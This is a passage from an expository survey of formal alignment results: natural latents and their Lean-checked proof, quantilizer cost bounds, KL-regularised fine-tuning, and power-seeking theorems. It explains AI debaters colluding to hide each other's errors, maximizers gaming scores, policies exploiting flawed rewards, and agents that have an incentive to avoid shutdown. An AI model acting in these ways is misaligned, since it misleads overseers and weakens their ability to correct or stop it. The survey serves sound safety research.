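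The claim about successors is further from practice. Developers decide whether to release a new model by testing it, and no AI system approves its successor by finding a proof in PA.

Cooperation between AI systems may also be bad for the people who rely on them. Duclaux and colleagues studied this because debaters that can predict each other well enough to cooperate could agree not to point out each other's mistakes.

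## Natural latents: a published proof that failed and its Lean-checked replacement

Nobody knows, in general, how the quantities inside a language model correspond to the concepts people use, which is one reason nobody can write a short proof of what a model will do. Two systems can make identical predictions with quite different hidden variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which one system's hidden variables can always be translated into another's. They also published a proof of a conjecture about these conditions in 2025, but the proof was wrong. A year later Lorell published a new proof in Lean.

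### Two observations and a hidden variable

Suppose an agent observes X and Y, and its model of the world also contains a latent variable, or latent, Λ, which it doesn't observe directly. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, X and Y are the exact molecular states of two separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium, and Λ is the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the state of one chunk gives almost no information about the state of the other. This property is called mediation. The temperature can also be measured from either chunk alone, which is called redundancy. A latent with both properties is a natural latent.

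Real cases satisfy these conditions only approximately, so each has an error measured in bits. H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. I(A;B|C) is the average amount that B reveals about A when C is already known. For an error of at most ε, the conditions for a "stochastic" natural latent are:

- Mediation: I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ ε.
- Redundancy: I(Λ;Y|X) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X|Y) ≤ ε.

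A "deterministic" natural latent has the same mediation condition but a stricter form of redundancy:

- Redundancy: H(Λ|X) ≤ ε and H(Λ|Y) ≤ ε.

The stochastic version requires only that Y adds almost nothing about Λ once X is known, even if Λ is still uncertain. In the deterministic version, X alone must determine Λ, and so must Y alone. For example, if a coin of unknown bias is tossed in two batches of 1,000, the batches are independent given the bias, and both give nearly the same estimate of it. But neither batch determines the tenth decimal place of the bias. A deterministic latent would have to be a rounded bias, and rounding makes mediation worse because the batches still share some information about the dropped digits.

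The two versions can be compared in a smaller case. Let X be a fair coin toss, and let Y be a copy of X that is flipped with probability 0.11. Knowing X leaves half a bit of uncertainty about Y. When X and Y agree, the latent Λ takes their common value with probability 0.95 and the opposite value with probability 0.05. When they disagree, Λ is a fair coin toss. The mediation error is 0.070 bits and the two stochastic redundancy errors are 0.103 bits each, for a total of 0.275 bits.

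Deterministic latents do worse here, with a lowest total error of 0.5 bits, about 1.82 times the stochastic total. If Λ is a constant, redundancy is perfect but the mediation error is 0.5. If Λ is a copy of X, mediation is perfect but H(Λ|Y) is 0.5. No other function of X and Y has a lower total. The four outcomes can be arranged in a ring, 00, 01, 11, 10, so that neighbours share a value of X or of Y. Each pair of neighbours to which a function gives different values adds a quarter of a bit to the redundancy errors, and any function that isn't constant has at least two such pairs.

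### What a natural latent guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem concerns two latents, Λ and Λ′. If Λ mediates between X and Y, and Λ′ can be recovered from either of them, then Λ determines Λ′. The idea is that X and Y can share information only through Λ, and both of them contain Λ′. The original proof uses diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a more compact one. Two inequalities are enough:

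H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ H(Λ′|X) + I(Λ′;X|Λ)

I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Λ′|Y)

Together they bound H(Λ′|Λ) by the sum of the three errors. In the coin example, let Λ be the bias and Λ′ the median of the first batch, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the error in predicting this median from the second batch is 0.058 bits, and the other two errors are zero. The bias therefore determines the median to within 0.058 bits.

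The second theorem is about translation. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X and Y, and each has a latent that mediates between X and Y. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is a deterministic natural latent. One direction follows from the first theorem. For the other, Bob could use either X or Y as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two, so Alice's latent must be a function of each. For variables with finitely many values, both theorems are stated precisely enough for a computer to check.

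A March 2025 draft by Wentworth and Lorell used a stochastic definition and needed the extra assumption that the two latents are independent given the observations. Without it, the relationship between any random noise in Alice's latent and the noise in Bob's is unspecified. The deterministic definition removes this problem but might exclude useful latents.

### The conjecture and the first proof

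On April 21, 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that considering only deterministic natural latents excludes nothing important. They conjectured that if X and Y have a stochastic natural latent with errors of at most ε, they also have a deterministic one with errors of roughly ε. A bound of 2ε or 3ε would be enough.

The conjecture is true when ε is zero. In that case the possible outcomes fall into blocks. Each value of X or Y occurs in only one block, and X and Y are independent within each block. The block's label is then a deterministic natural latent. A stochastic latent can add noise to this label, but the noise is easy to remove. When ε is small but not zero, the blocks are no longer cleanly separated, and it is not obvious where to draw the boundaries.

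In August they announced a proof with a bound of 9ε and closed the bounty. The argument in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* has two stages. The first replaces Λ with a "resampled" latent, drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given Y alone, which makes one redundancy condition exact. The second improves the resampled latent until no error can be reduced without increasing another. Any two values of the latent that can occur with the same X and Y are then interchangeable, so they can be merged. After all the merging, the latent is a function of the observations.

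The first stage depends on a lemma from another of their posts, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, that resampling increases the other redundancy error to at most 9ε. The lemma's proof also has a scaling step, which replaces Λ with a variable that equals Λ with a tiny probability z and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by z, so a bound that holds for very small errors must hold for all of them.

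Next, the proof approximates each error by a squared distance. The errors are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are hard to combine because they don't obey the triangle inequality. For two nearly equal distributions P and Q, the divergence is close to twice Σ(√P − √Q)², the squared Hellinger distance. The Hellinger distance does obey the triangle inequality, so three steps of length √ε cover at most 3√ε, and squaring this gives 9ε.

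### The invalid step

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty. When it closed, they decided to study the proof and improve its constant instead. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) recall finding the fatal flaw after about 20 hours and then spending several days confirming it. They reported it in October 2025.

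The proof fails at the Hellinger approximation, which is accurate only if the ratio of P to Q is close to 1 for each outcome that matters. Scaling an outcome's probabilities under P and Q from p and q down to zp and zq doesn't change their ratio. When p is 100 times q, the divergence is about 4.5 times the squared Hellinger distance instead of twice, however small z is. This factor grows without limit as p/q increases.

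The lemma itself is false. Gillen and Harwood's first counterexample exceeded the bound of 9, and with Lorell's help they found others in which resampling multiplies the error by arbitrarily large factors.

Numerical tests had seemed to support the lemma. The post that stated it included a search over distributions in which the worst ratio appeared to be about 4. Wentworth and Lorell had found counterexamples in their own tests, but nearly all the probability was on a single outcome, and they attributed the results to rounding error. Gillen spent a full day looking for the same supposed error in his code. He and Harwood had to switch to arbitrary-precision arithmetic to rule it out, and then found a bug in that software.

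A formal version would have stopped at this step, because replacing a divergence with its approximation in Lean requires proving a bound on the omitted terms, and no such bound exists here. The post has a subsection on whether the approximation is valid, but it shows only that P and Q become close in absolute terms.

The false lemma doesn't affect the theorems in the September 2025 version of *Natural Latents*, which uses the deterministic definition throughout. It also doesn't disprove the conjecture.

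### Partial repairs

Wentworth and Lorell posted their repair attempts as they worked. One attempt produced a correct theorem, with a short proof that they found with a language model's help. If the original distribution P is changed so that one redundancy condition holds exactly, and the result is then changed so that the other does, the divergence from P to the final distribution is at most the sum of the divergences from P for each change made separately. But the failed lemma's error is measured from the resampled distribution, and a bound measured from P doesn't control it. The divergence weights each outcome by its probability under the distribution it starts from, and an outcome that is very rare under P may be much more common after resampling.

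At the end of October, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proved a version of the lemma that measures error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. This divergence compares both distributions with their average, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so the geometric argument works. After resampling, each error is at most five times the sum of the three original errors. This repairs the first stage of the proof, but only for the new measure, and Lorell said he had no firm reason to prefer that measure except that the proof worked.

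Gillen and Harwood kept working on the original conjecture. Harwood noted in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that the constant and copy latents are always available, so some deterministic latent has a total error no greater than the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent had a total error of at least a fixed fraction of that minimum. But a comment on their January 2026 post showed that this bound doesn't hold in general. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, although all three quantities equal k bits.

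By then they almost had a proof for one special case, in which X and Y each have two equally likely values. The highest ratio of deterministic to stochastic error in that case is about 1.818, and the example with a flip probability of 0.11 comes very close to it. In long searches over larger distributions, they found no higher ratio. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two.

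### The Lean proof

It took seven months. On August 11, 2026, Lorell published a Lean 4 proof after about a month of experiments with language models, which he used both to formalize the problem and to search for proofs. The theorem says that there is a constant C such that, for all X and Y with finitely many values, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [I(X;Y|V) + I(V;Y|X) + I(V;X|Y)]

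for every latent V. The left side is the total deterministic error of Γ, and the right side is C times the total stochastic error of V. The order of the quantifiers is important. Because C comes first, the same number has to work for variables with two values and for variables with two billion. Γ comes before V, so a single function competes with every stochastic latent at once.

The proof gives C = 1771. The bounty asked about three separate errors of at most ε each, which add up to at most 3ε, so in those terms the bound is 5313ε, far above 2ε or 3ε. For binary variables, some constant or copy latent always has a total error of at most half a bit, so the theorem adds nothing unless the stochastic error is below 0.0003 bits. It establishes that a universal constant exists, which nobody had proved before.

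Lean also made a practical difference to the search for a proof. Someone else had spent around two weeks prompting Claude Fable to prove the conjecture, and the model claimed a similar result with a large constant. When asked to formalize it in Lean, the model found and repaired flaws dozens of times and always seemed a few sessions away from finishing. After another week, that person gave up without knowing how much of the argument was valid.

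### From 1771 to 96

Claude Fable soon reduced the constant to 698. Claude Opus 5 rebuilt that version and found no `sorry` and only Lean's three standard axioms. Both numbers were correct, but Opus 5 noticed that the headline figure of 698 came from a theorem about an intermediate quantity, while the main theorems, which other projects would import, still had 1771.

A later contribution to the same Lean project reduced the constant to 96, and the person who posted it was optimistic about reaching single digits soon. With a constant of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic one with a total error of at most 0.96 bits, compared with 17.7 bits when the constant was 1771. Neither guarantee is useful for variables that have only two values, because a total error of half a bit is always achievable there.

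C also cannot fall below about 1.81, as the example with the flip probability of 0.11 shows. Lorell's tests repeatedly gave about 1.838, and he thought the true constant might be near that. Another contributor doubted it, offered a Lean proof that C must be above 1.9, and then posted code for a bound of 1.948. That is higher than anything the numerical searches had found, so the searches, which had looked quite convincing, had again missed the worst cases.

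### Is it the right theorem?

Language models largely wrote Lorell's Lean proof, so they could have proved something slightly different from the conjecture, but there is unusually good evidence that they didn't. Before the proof appeared, someone else had formalized the conjecture without AI. That person then adapted Lorell's proof to the earlier statement with a little connecting code, and checked the result with Comparator, a tool designed to catch proofs that exploit weaknesses in the usual checks. If either version had defined entropy or one of the errors wrongly, the adaptation would probably have failed. Two people could still misunderstand the conjecture in the same way, but it is short, so that seems unlikely.

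Another contributor, working mainly with GPT 5.6, extended the result to more than two variables, producing a Lean proof with a bound that depends on the number of variables. He read the formal statement and was happy with it, and only afterwards noticed that it covered "weak" natural latents, which can be recovered from all the variables but one. He had meant "strong" ones, which can be recovered from any single variable. With two variables the definitions coincide, because leaving one out leaves a single variable. With 1,000 rolls of a die they are very different, because any 999 rolls give a good estimate of the die's bias, while a single roll gives almost no information about it.

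This mistake is easy to make. The March draft of *Natural Latents* used the weak definition. The September version uses the strong one, but it still supports its die example with the weak condition, that any 999 rolls give about the same estimate. The contributor later added Lean proofs for strong latents and for all the cases between weak and strong.

The precise statement also made it easier to test a stronger one. One reader disliked the sum of errors and wanted a deterministic latent with no more mediation error than the stochastic one, and redundancy errors larger by at most a constant factor. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample that can be checked by hand. It uses the same X and Y as before, with a stochastic latent V that reveals X with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank. V has 99 percent of the mediation error of a constant, and its redundancy errors add up to 0.005 bits. A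 constant is ruled out because its mediation error is slightly higher than V's, and every other deterministic latent has at least 0.5 bits of redundancy error, 100 times as much as V. Lowering the probability from 0.01 can make this factor arbitrarily large.

The counterexample also shows why adding the errors helps. A stochastic latent can reach any compromise between two deterministic latents by mixing them at random, while a deterministic latent must be one or the other. When only the total error counts, the constant latent's slightly higher mediation error is not a problem.

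### What the proof leaves unexplained

Lorell didn't publish the proof in prose or try to explain where 1771 comes from. When a reader asked whether the difficulty came from missing theory or from an unnatural conjecture, he had no answer. The theorem is certainly true, but so far no one has learned much from it about why it is true.

This is the main reason people kept working on the constant. A nearly exact bound would have to use the problem's real structure, while a proof that loses a factor of several hundred probably makes little use of it. Lorell also wants a constructive proof, which would show how to build Γ from a given stochastic latent. For finite variables one could in principle try every function, but even if X and Y have only four values each, there are more than 10 billion ways to group the 16 outcomes.

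### The wider claim about shared concepts

Alignment researchers are interested in natural latents because an AI system that shares people's concepts should be easier to instruct and inspect. They hope that very different minds will converge on the same latents, so that a word like "temperature" corresponds to something inside the AI as well. *Natural Latents* offers an argument for this but no theorem. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between X and Y, so one might expect a system with limited capacity to use it for prediction. It is also the largest variable that can be recovered from either one, so it should be useful to a system that can't rely on every input. The mathematics does not show that training a neural network will produce such a system.

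Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that modern networks develop similar internal representations. This is encouraging, but the networks learn from much the same human text and images, which could explain the similarity without natural latents.

Applying the translation theorem to a real system requires further assumptions. Someone has to choose X and Y and identify a variable inside the network that mediates between them. Many pairs of observations have no interesting natural latent. Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that a translation exists, and that translation might be too complicated to find or compute.

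Alice and Bob must also make exactly the same predictions about X and Y, because even a small difference can give them very different natural latents. Suppose X and Y are strings of a million bits each, and Alice is certain that both are all zeros. Bob agrees with probability 0.999, but thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that both are copies of the same random string. The divergence of Bob's predictions from Alice's is less than 0.002 bits. A constant is a perfect natural latent for Alice, but it has a mediation error of about 1,000 bits for Bob, whose own natural latent is the string itself.

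*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* compares natural latents with condensation, another formal account of when two agents will use the same latent variables. Each account requires its own assumptions about how agents choose their models, and experiments would have to determine whether trained networks meet either set. The claim that AI systems will share human concepts is still informal, even though the conjecture about deterministic latents has now been checked.

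## Quantilizers: a short bound on expected cost

Even an AI system that shares people's concepts can receive a badly specified goal. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that maximizes its winnings on the stock market and causes a crash, because its goal doesn't mention crashes. It announces Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016), which suggests that such a system should choose at random among the better actions that people might take anyway. Her bound on the expected cost of doing so has a two-line proof.

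### The definition and the bound

A quantilizer has a base distribution D over actions (for example, how likely a person is to take each one), a utility function U that scores them, and a number q between 0 and 1. It keeps the best-scoring actions until their total base probability reaches q, then samples from them in proportion to D. With q = 1, it samples from D itself. As q shrinks, it approaches maximizing U over the actions that have nonzero probability under D.

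With 1,000 equally likely actions and q = 0.05, the quantilizer picks one of the top 50, each with probability 0.02. That is 20 times the base probability of 0.001. In general, let Q(a) be the probability that it takes action a. This is D(a)/q above the cutoff, 0 below it, and something in between for an action that straddles it. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the expected cost of action a, which the designers may not know. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

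Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's. To bound the probability of a particular outcome, let c(a) be the chance that action a causes it. With q = 0.05, an outcome with base probability 0.001 has probability at most 0.02 under the quantilizer. A maximizer would cause the outcome with certainty if an action certain to cause it had the highest score. Once the base probability reaches q, the bound is at least 1 and rules nothing out.

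### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Suppose the designers know only that costs are nonnegative and that the base distribution's expected cost is at most k. For any strategy S, let r be the largest value of S(a)/D(a). By the same multiplication, the expected cost of S is at most rk. It equals rk if the whole cost falls on the action with the largest ratio. So S guarantees an expected cost of at most k/q only if S(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a.

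Among the strategies that satisfy this cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility. If M is the utility at the cutoff, then

E_Q[U] − E_S[U] = Σ (Q(a) − S(a))(U(a) − M),

because Q and S both add up to 1 and the terms with M cancel. Above the cutoff, Q is at the cap, so neither factor is negative. Below it, Q is zero and neither factor is positive. No term in the sum can be negative, so S can't do better than Q.

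This optimality theorem does not determine which q to use. If the utilities of the 1,000 actions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top fraction q has an average utility of about 1 − q/2, and the guaranteed result after costs is 1 − q/2 − k/q. For k = 0.00125, the best choice is q = 0.05, which gives a guarantee of 0.95. If k is actually 0.05, the guarantee at q = 0.05 falls to −0.025, compared with 0.45 for plain imitation (q = 1).

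A comment on the post *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests a simpler method that is almost as good, which is to draw N actions from D and take the best. The chosen action costs at most as much as all N together, so its expected cost is at most N times the expected cost of a single draw from D. With N = 20, the bound is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.05. In the example above, the average utility is about 0.95, compared with 0.975 for the quantilizer.

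### Ties, cutoffs and infinite costs

Both proofs are complete and elementary, but the published definitions need care. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, lists the actions from worst to best and lets the cutoff be any action whose utility equals the threshold. The cutoff action gets the probability left over from the actions after it. Take four equally likely actions with the same utility and q = 1/2. If the last action is the cutoff, it gets probability 1, twice the cap of 1/2. If the first action is the cutoff, the other three get 1/2 each and the first gets −1/2. An attempt to prove in Lean that Q is a probability distribution would therefore fail.

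*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) avoids the choice by dividing the remaining probability among tied actions in proportion to D. Its threshold is the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the numbers M for which actions scoring above M have total probability at most q. When q = 1, every number qualifies, so there is no lower bound. A reader can take the threshold to be minus infinity, but Mathlib's infimum for real numbers returns 0 here. Under a direct translation, the quantilizer would therefore never take an action with negative utility, when it should just imitate D.

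It is easier to list the conditions that a quantilizer must meet and allow any way of breaking ties. For a finite set of actions A, with the declarations of the variables left out, a Lean version might look like this:

```
structure IsQuantilizer (q : ℝ) (D Q U : A → ℝ) : Prop where
  nonneg : ∀ a, 0 ≤ Q a
  total  : ∑ a, Q a = 1
  cap    : ∀ a, Q a ≤ D a / q
  cutoff : ∃ M, ∀ a, (U a > M → Q a = D a / q) ∧
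                     (U a < M → Q a = 0)

theorem cost_bound (h : IsQuantilizer q D Q U)
    (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a) :
    ∑ a, Q a * c a ≤ (∑ a, D a * c a) / q
```

The first line declares that q is a real number and that D, Q and U each assign a real number to every action. `Prop` makes the structure a proposition. `∀ a` means "for every action a", `∃ M` means "there is a number M", and `∑ a` adds over all actions. `nonneg` and `total` make Q a probability distribution, and `cap` is the inequality from the proof. In `cutoff`, the arrow means "implies" and `∧` means "and". Actions above M get their full share, actions below M get nothing, and actions at M can share the rest in any way the cap allows. In the theorem, `h` is a proof that Q is a quantilizer, `hc` is a proof that no cost is negative, and the last line is the bound.

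The proof of `cost_bound` uses only `cap` and `hc`, not the utility function, so the same bound holds for any strategy that satisfies the cap, even one with very low utility. A formalization should also prove that some Q meets all four conditions whenever D is a probability distribution and 0 < q ≤ 1. Otherwise, an error in the definition could make the theorem vacuously true.

For infinitely many actions, the cap has to apply to measurable sets instead of single actions, since each action may have probability zero, and U has to be measurable. Mathlib's measure theory can express all of this, but whether the bound holds can depend on which integral is used. Suppose D takes action n with probability 1/2ⁿ, at a cost of 2ⁿ. The base's expected cost is then infinite. If action 1 has the highest utility, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 always takes it, at a cost of 2. Mathlib's Bochner integral is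 0 when a function isn't integrable, so the bound would become 2 ≤ 0, which is false. With Mathlib's integral for nonnegative functions, the bound is true but useless, because its right side is infinite.

The cost bound and the optimality theorem are both stated precisely enough for a computer to check. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a formalization of either, though the Manifund funding proposal *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* mentions quantilizers as a possible target.

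### Hidden benefits

Costs can't be negative in these theorems, so an action may be worse than its score but never better. Carey relaxes this by adding to the utility an unknown "implicit reward", which is known only to average at least −k under D. If it is also at most b for every action, a quantilizer's expected loss from it is at most k/q + (1 − q)b/q. With q = 0.05, k = 0 and b = 1, this bound is 19. It is this large because the base distribution may contain many slightly beneficial actions that offset a few terrible ones, and the quantilizer may select the terrible ones. The theorem will be precise enough for a computer to check once the cutoff is repaired.

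If the implicit reward is at least −b but has no upper limit, quantilizing no longer gives the best guarantee. Maximizing U guarantees max U − b, and imitation guarantees the average of U under D minus k. Carey's Theorem 8 is meant to show that no strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these two numbers, but it is false as printed. It states that for any strategy, some permitted implicit reward limits the result to at most the first number and at most the second. Suppose the maximum of U is 1, its average under D is 0.5, b = 0.1 and k = 0.05. The maximizer then gets at least 0.9 under every permitted implicit reward, so none can limit it to the second number, 0.45. Changing "and" to "or" makes the theorem true.

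If the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. The printed theorem is again stronger than its proof supports. In the printed version, a single implicit reward can make the expected result minus infinity, which is impossible with finitely many actions and finite rewards. The proof shows that for every target, however low, some implicit reward brings the expected result down to it. With the quantifiers in that order, this theorem is also precise enough for a computer to check.

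Carey tested quantilizers trained on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. They did better than the maximizers, which gamed the score in all three. The comparison with plain imitation was less favorable. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better than imitation at controlling a hopping robot, although it had no guarantee on that task. Quantilizers had a guarantee at pinball but did somewhat worse than imitation. The trained networks only approximated quantilizers, so these results are weak evidence for or against the theorem.

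### Many choices in a row

The bound covers only a single choice. Suppose a disaster happens only if an agent takes a certain action three times in a row, and the base probability of the action is 0.01 each time, so the base probability of disaster is one in a million. If the action scores highest each time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always takes it, and the disaster is certain. Each choice multiplies the probability of the action by 100, the most the bound allows, so the three choices together multiply the probability of disaster by a million.

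Quantilizing once over complete plans avoids this, since the disaster then has probability at most 0.0001, but it gives up most of the benefit. For example, suppose the base distribution wins or loses 1 with equal probability in each of 10,000 rounds. Complete plans in the top 1 percent gain about 267 each on average, while quantilizing each round separately with q = 0.5 gains 10,000. MIRI reports that Jessica Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

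Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, makes the intermediate assumption that the unknown cost in a finite Markov decision process is a penalty on each state, summed over time. A policy's worst case then depends on the state whose share of discounted time it increases most, relative to a base policy. A "quantilal" policy has the best guaranteed reward after this penalty, and Kosoy proves that an algorithm can compute one exactly in polynomial time. The claim that such a policy exists is ready for a computer to check. The claim about running time, like the similar claims about debate, still needs supporting proof libraries.

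*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers agents whose observed reward is false in some states. It proves that even an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward can do almost as badly as possible. Choosing randomly among states with high observed reward helps. Suppose 100 of 10,000 states have false rewards, observed rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. If it settles in a random state from the 1,000 with the highest observed rewards, it has at least a 90 percent chance of avoiding the false ones and getting a true reward of at least 0.9, so its expected true reward is at least 0.81. This calculation is precise enough for a computer to check, but it ignores what happens while the agent explores, and the paper's assumptions exclude traps from which the agent can't escape.

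### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning commonly use a looser constraint. As *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes it, they maximize expected reward minus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)),

where π is the new policy and π₀ the base policy. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 has a divergence of at most log 20, or about 3. The reverse does not hold, because KL divergence limits the average of the log-ratio and not its maximum. Take an action with base probability one in a million. The quantilizer takes it with probability at most 1 in 50,000, but another policy with a divergence below 3 can take it a quarter of the time.

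A KL penalty fails when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors are not exponentially rare. The result is stated precisely enough for a computer to check: a policy can reach arbitrarily high expected reward with arbitrarily small divergence by putting slightly more probability on actions with enormous errors.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, ask what happens when the base policy is only a model of a trusted one. Their first proposition is short and ready for a computer to check. In it, a trusted person never takes a certain action, an imitator gives it a small probability, and the new policy copies the imitator. The person and the new policy are both close to the imitator in KL divergence, but the new policy's divergence from the person is infinite. Quantilizers have the same problem. If the imitator gives the action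 probability 0.001, a quantilizer may take it with probability 0.02.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and gives more weight to shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people will behave as they always have until some new event occurs, and will then maximize U. This fits all the data so far, and if it takes 20 extra bits to describe, it keeps at least about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary hypothesis. An agent can therefore switch to near-optimal behaviour after the event while its KL divergence from the imitator is only about 20 bits over its whole lifetime. More data helps very little, because simple new events keep occurring. They also fine-tuned the language model Mixtral and found that the base model still gave simple behaviour some probability, which the agent exploited. The theorem probably can't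 be checked by computer until proof libraries include the universal Bayesian mixture and a theory of program length.

With q = 0.05, a quantilizer that chooses among entire lifetimes of behaviour would raise that one-in-a-million chance to at most 1 in 50,000. But nobody can rank entire lifetimes by utility, and the bound no longer holds if the quantilizer chooses step by step.

### Where a safe base distribution would come from

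The alignment claim is that quantilizing makes a powerful system with a flawed goal safe enough to use. This requires a base distribution much safer than the quantilizer has to be. With q = 0.05, keeping the quantilizer's chance of disaster below 1 in 1,000 requires a chance below 1 in 20,000 under the base distribution. Supporting that figure with 95 percent confidence would require about 60,000 sampled actions without a disaster, and reviewers who can recognize one. Repeated decisions make the requirement stricter, because at a risk of 2 percent each, 50 independent decisions have a 64 percent chance of causing at least one disaster.

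*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would choose the level of risk. No theorem about quantilizers supplies a safe distribution or shows that costs in the real world don't compound. Lowering q will often seem to improve performance until the system fails, which makes q harder to choose by trial and error. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. Drawing N actions from a base model and taking the best needs no special training, but the base model must be worth sampling from.

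*Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that quantilize. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely hand its decisions to a maximizer if the base distribution gives that a very low probability. But running an optimizer is ordinary for people who write software, so a base distribution that imitates them would give it a substantial probability.

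## Power-seeking theorems: counting arguments on finite decision problems

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom in 2012, that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. For example, an AI system can't cure a disease after someone has switched it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and power is the usual example of a convergent subgoal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of the claim for small, fully specified environments by counting reward functions.

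### A definition of power

The environments are Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. A reward function R gives each state a number, and the agent maximizes the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

Let V(s, γ) be the highest expected sum that any policy can achieve from state s under R. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

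POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the expectation averages over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. Since γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), the factor in front turns the remaining sum into a weighted average. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an agent could expect from now on if it learned its reward function and then acted optimally.

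Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has POWER 1/2. A state with a choice between two permanent destinations has POWER 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers, and a choice among three gives 3/4. Delay reduces POWER. In an example from *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner 2019), the first version of the paper, the agent must wait one step before choosing among three destinations. Its POWER is 1/2 + γ/4, which exceeds the 2/3 for an immediate choice between two only if γ is above 2/3.

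The definition assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any reward function. By this measure, anyone who can choose a lottery ticket has the power to win the lottery, because one of the available choices is the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a variant that uses the policies an agent knows about. The AI Alignment Forum post *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies* objects more generally that parts of the formalization fit the intuitive concepts poorly, and proposes an alternative that is harder to work with. A proof assistant can't settle these objections, because they are about the choice of definition.

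### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues use permutations of the states to define "most" precisely over the infinite set of reward functions. Permuting the states rearranges the same reward values among them. The orbit of a reward function R is the set of all reward functions that this can produce. With four states and four different rewards, the orbit has 24 members. If three of the rewards are equal, it has four.

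Let f and g be two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as the probabilities that two actions are optimal. The statement f ≥ₘₒₛₜ g means that in every orbit, at least as many members have f > g as have f < g. The full definition permutes distributions over reward functions in the same way, and a single reward function is the special case of a distribution that gives that function probability 1.

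The relation ≥ₘₒₛₜ is weaker than "most" in ordinary English, because an even split is enough. Ties count for neither side, so if all rewards are equal, f ≥ₘₒₛₜ g and g ≥ₘₒₛₜ f can both hold. The relation also compares only two things at a time. In one of the paper's environments, an agent can shut down, enter the left room or enter the right room. For most reward functions, shutdown has no more POWER than the left room, and for most, the left room has no more than the right. But as Turner and colleagues point out, these needn't be the same reward functions, so it doesn't follow that most reward functions satisfy both comparisons.

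### The counting argument

Suppose shutting down leads to one final outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18.

The general proof needs only part of this count. In each of the 6 assignments that favour shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one fixed other outcome makes staying on optimal. Swapping again restores the original assignment, so different assignments give different results. At least 6 assignments therefore favour staying on, which is enough for ≥ₘₒₛₜ.

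The paper's Theorem 6.13 extends this to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent cares only about the share of time that it eventually spends in each state, and each achievable set of shares is an option. An option is undominated if it is the only best one under some reward function. Let A and B be two sets of options available from the same starting state, and assume that

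- some permutation that only swaps pairs of states turns every option in A into an option in B, and
- no undominated option outside A and B spends time in a state that an option in A or B visits.

Then the probability that B contains an optimal option is ≥ₘₒₛₜ the probability that A does.

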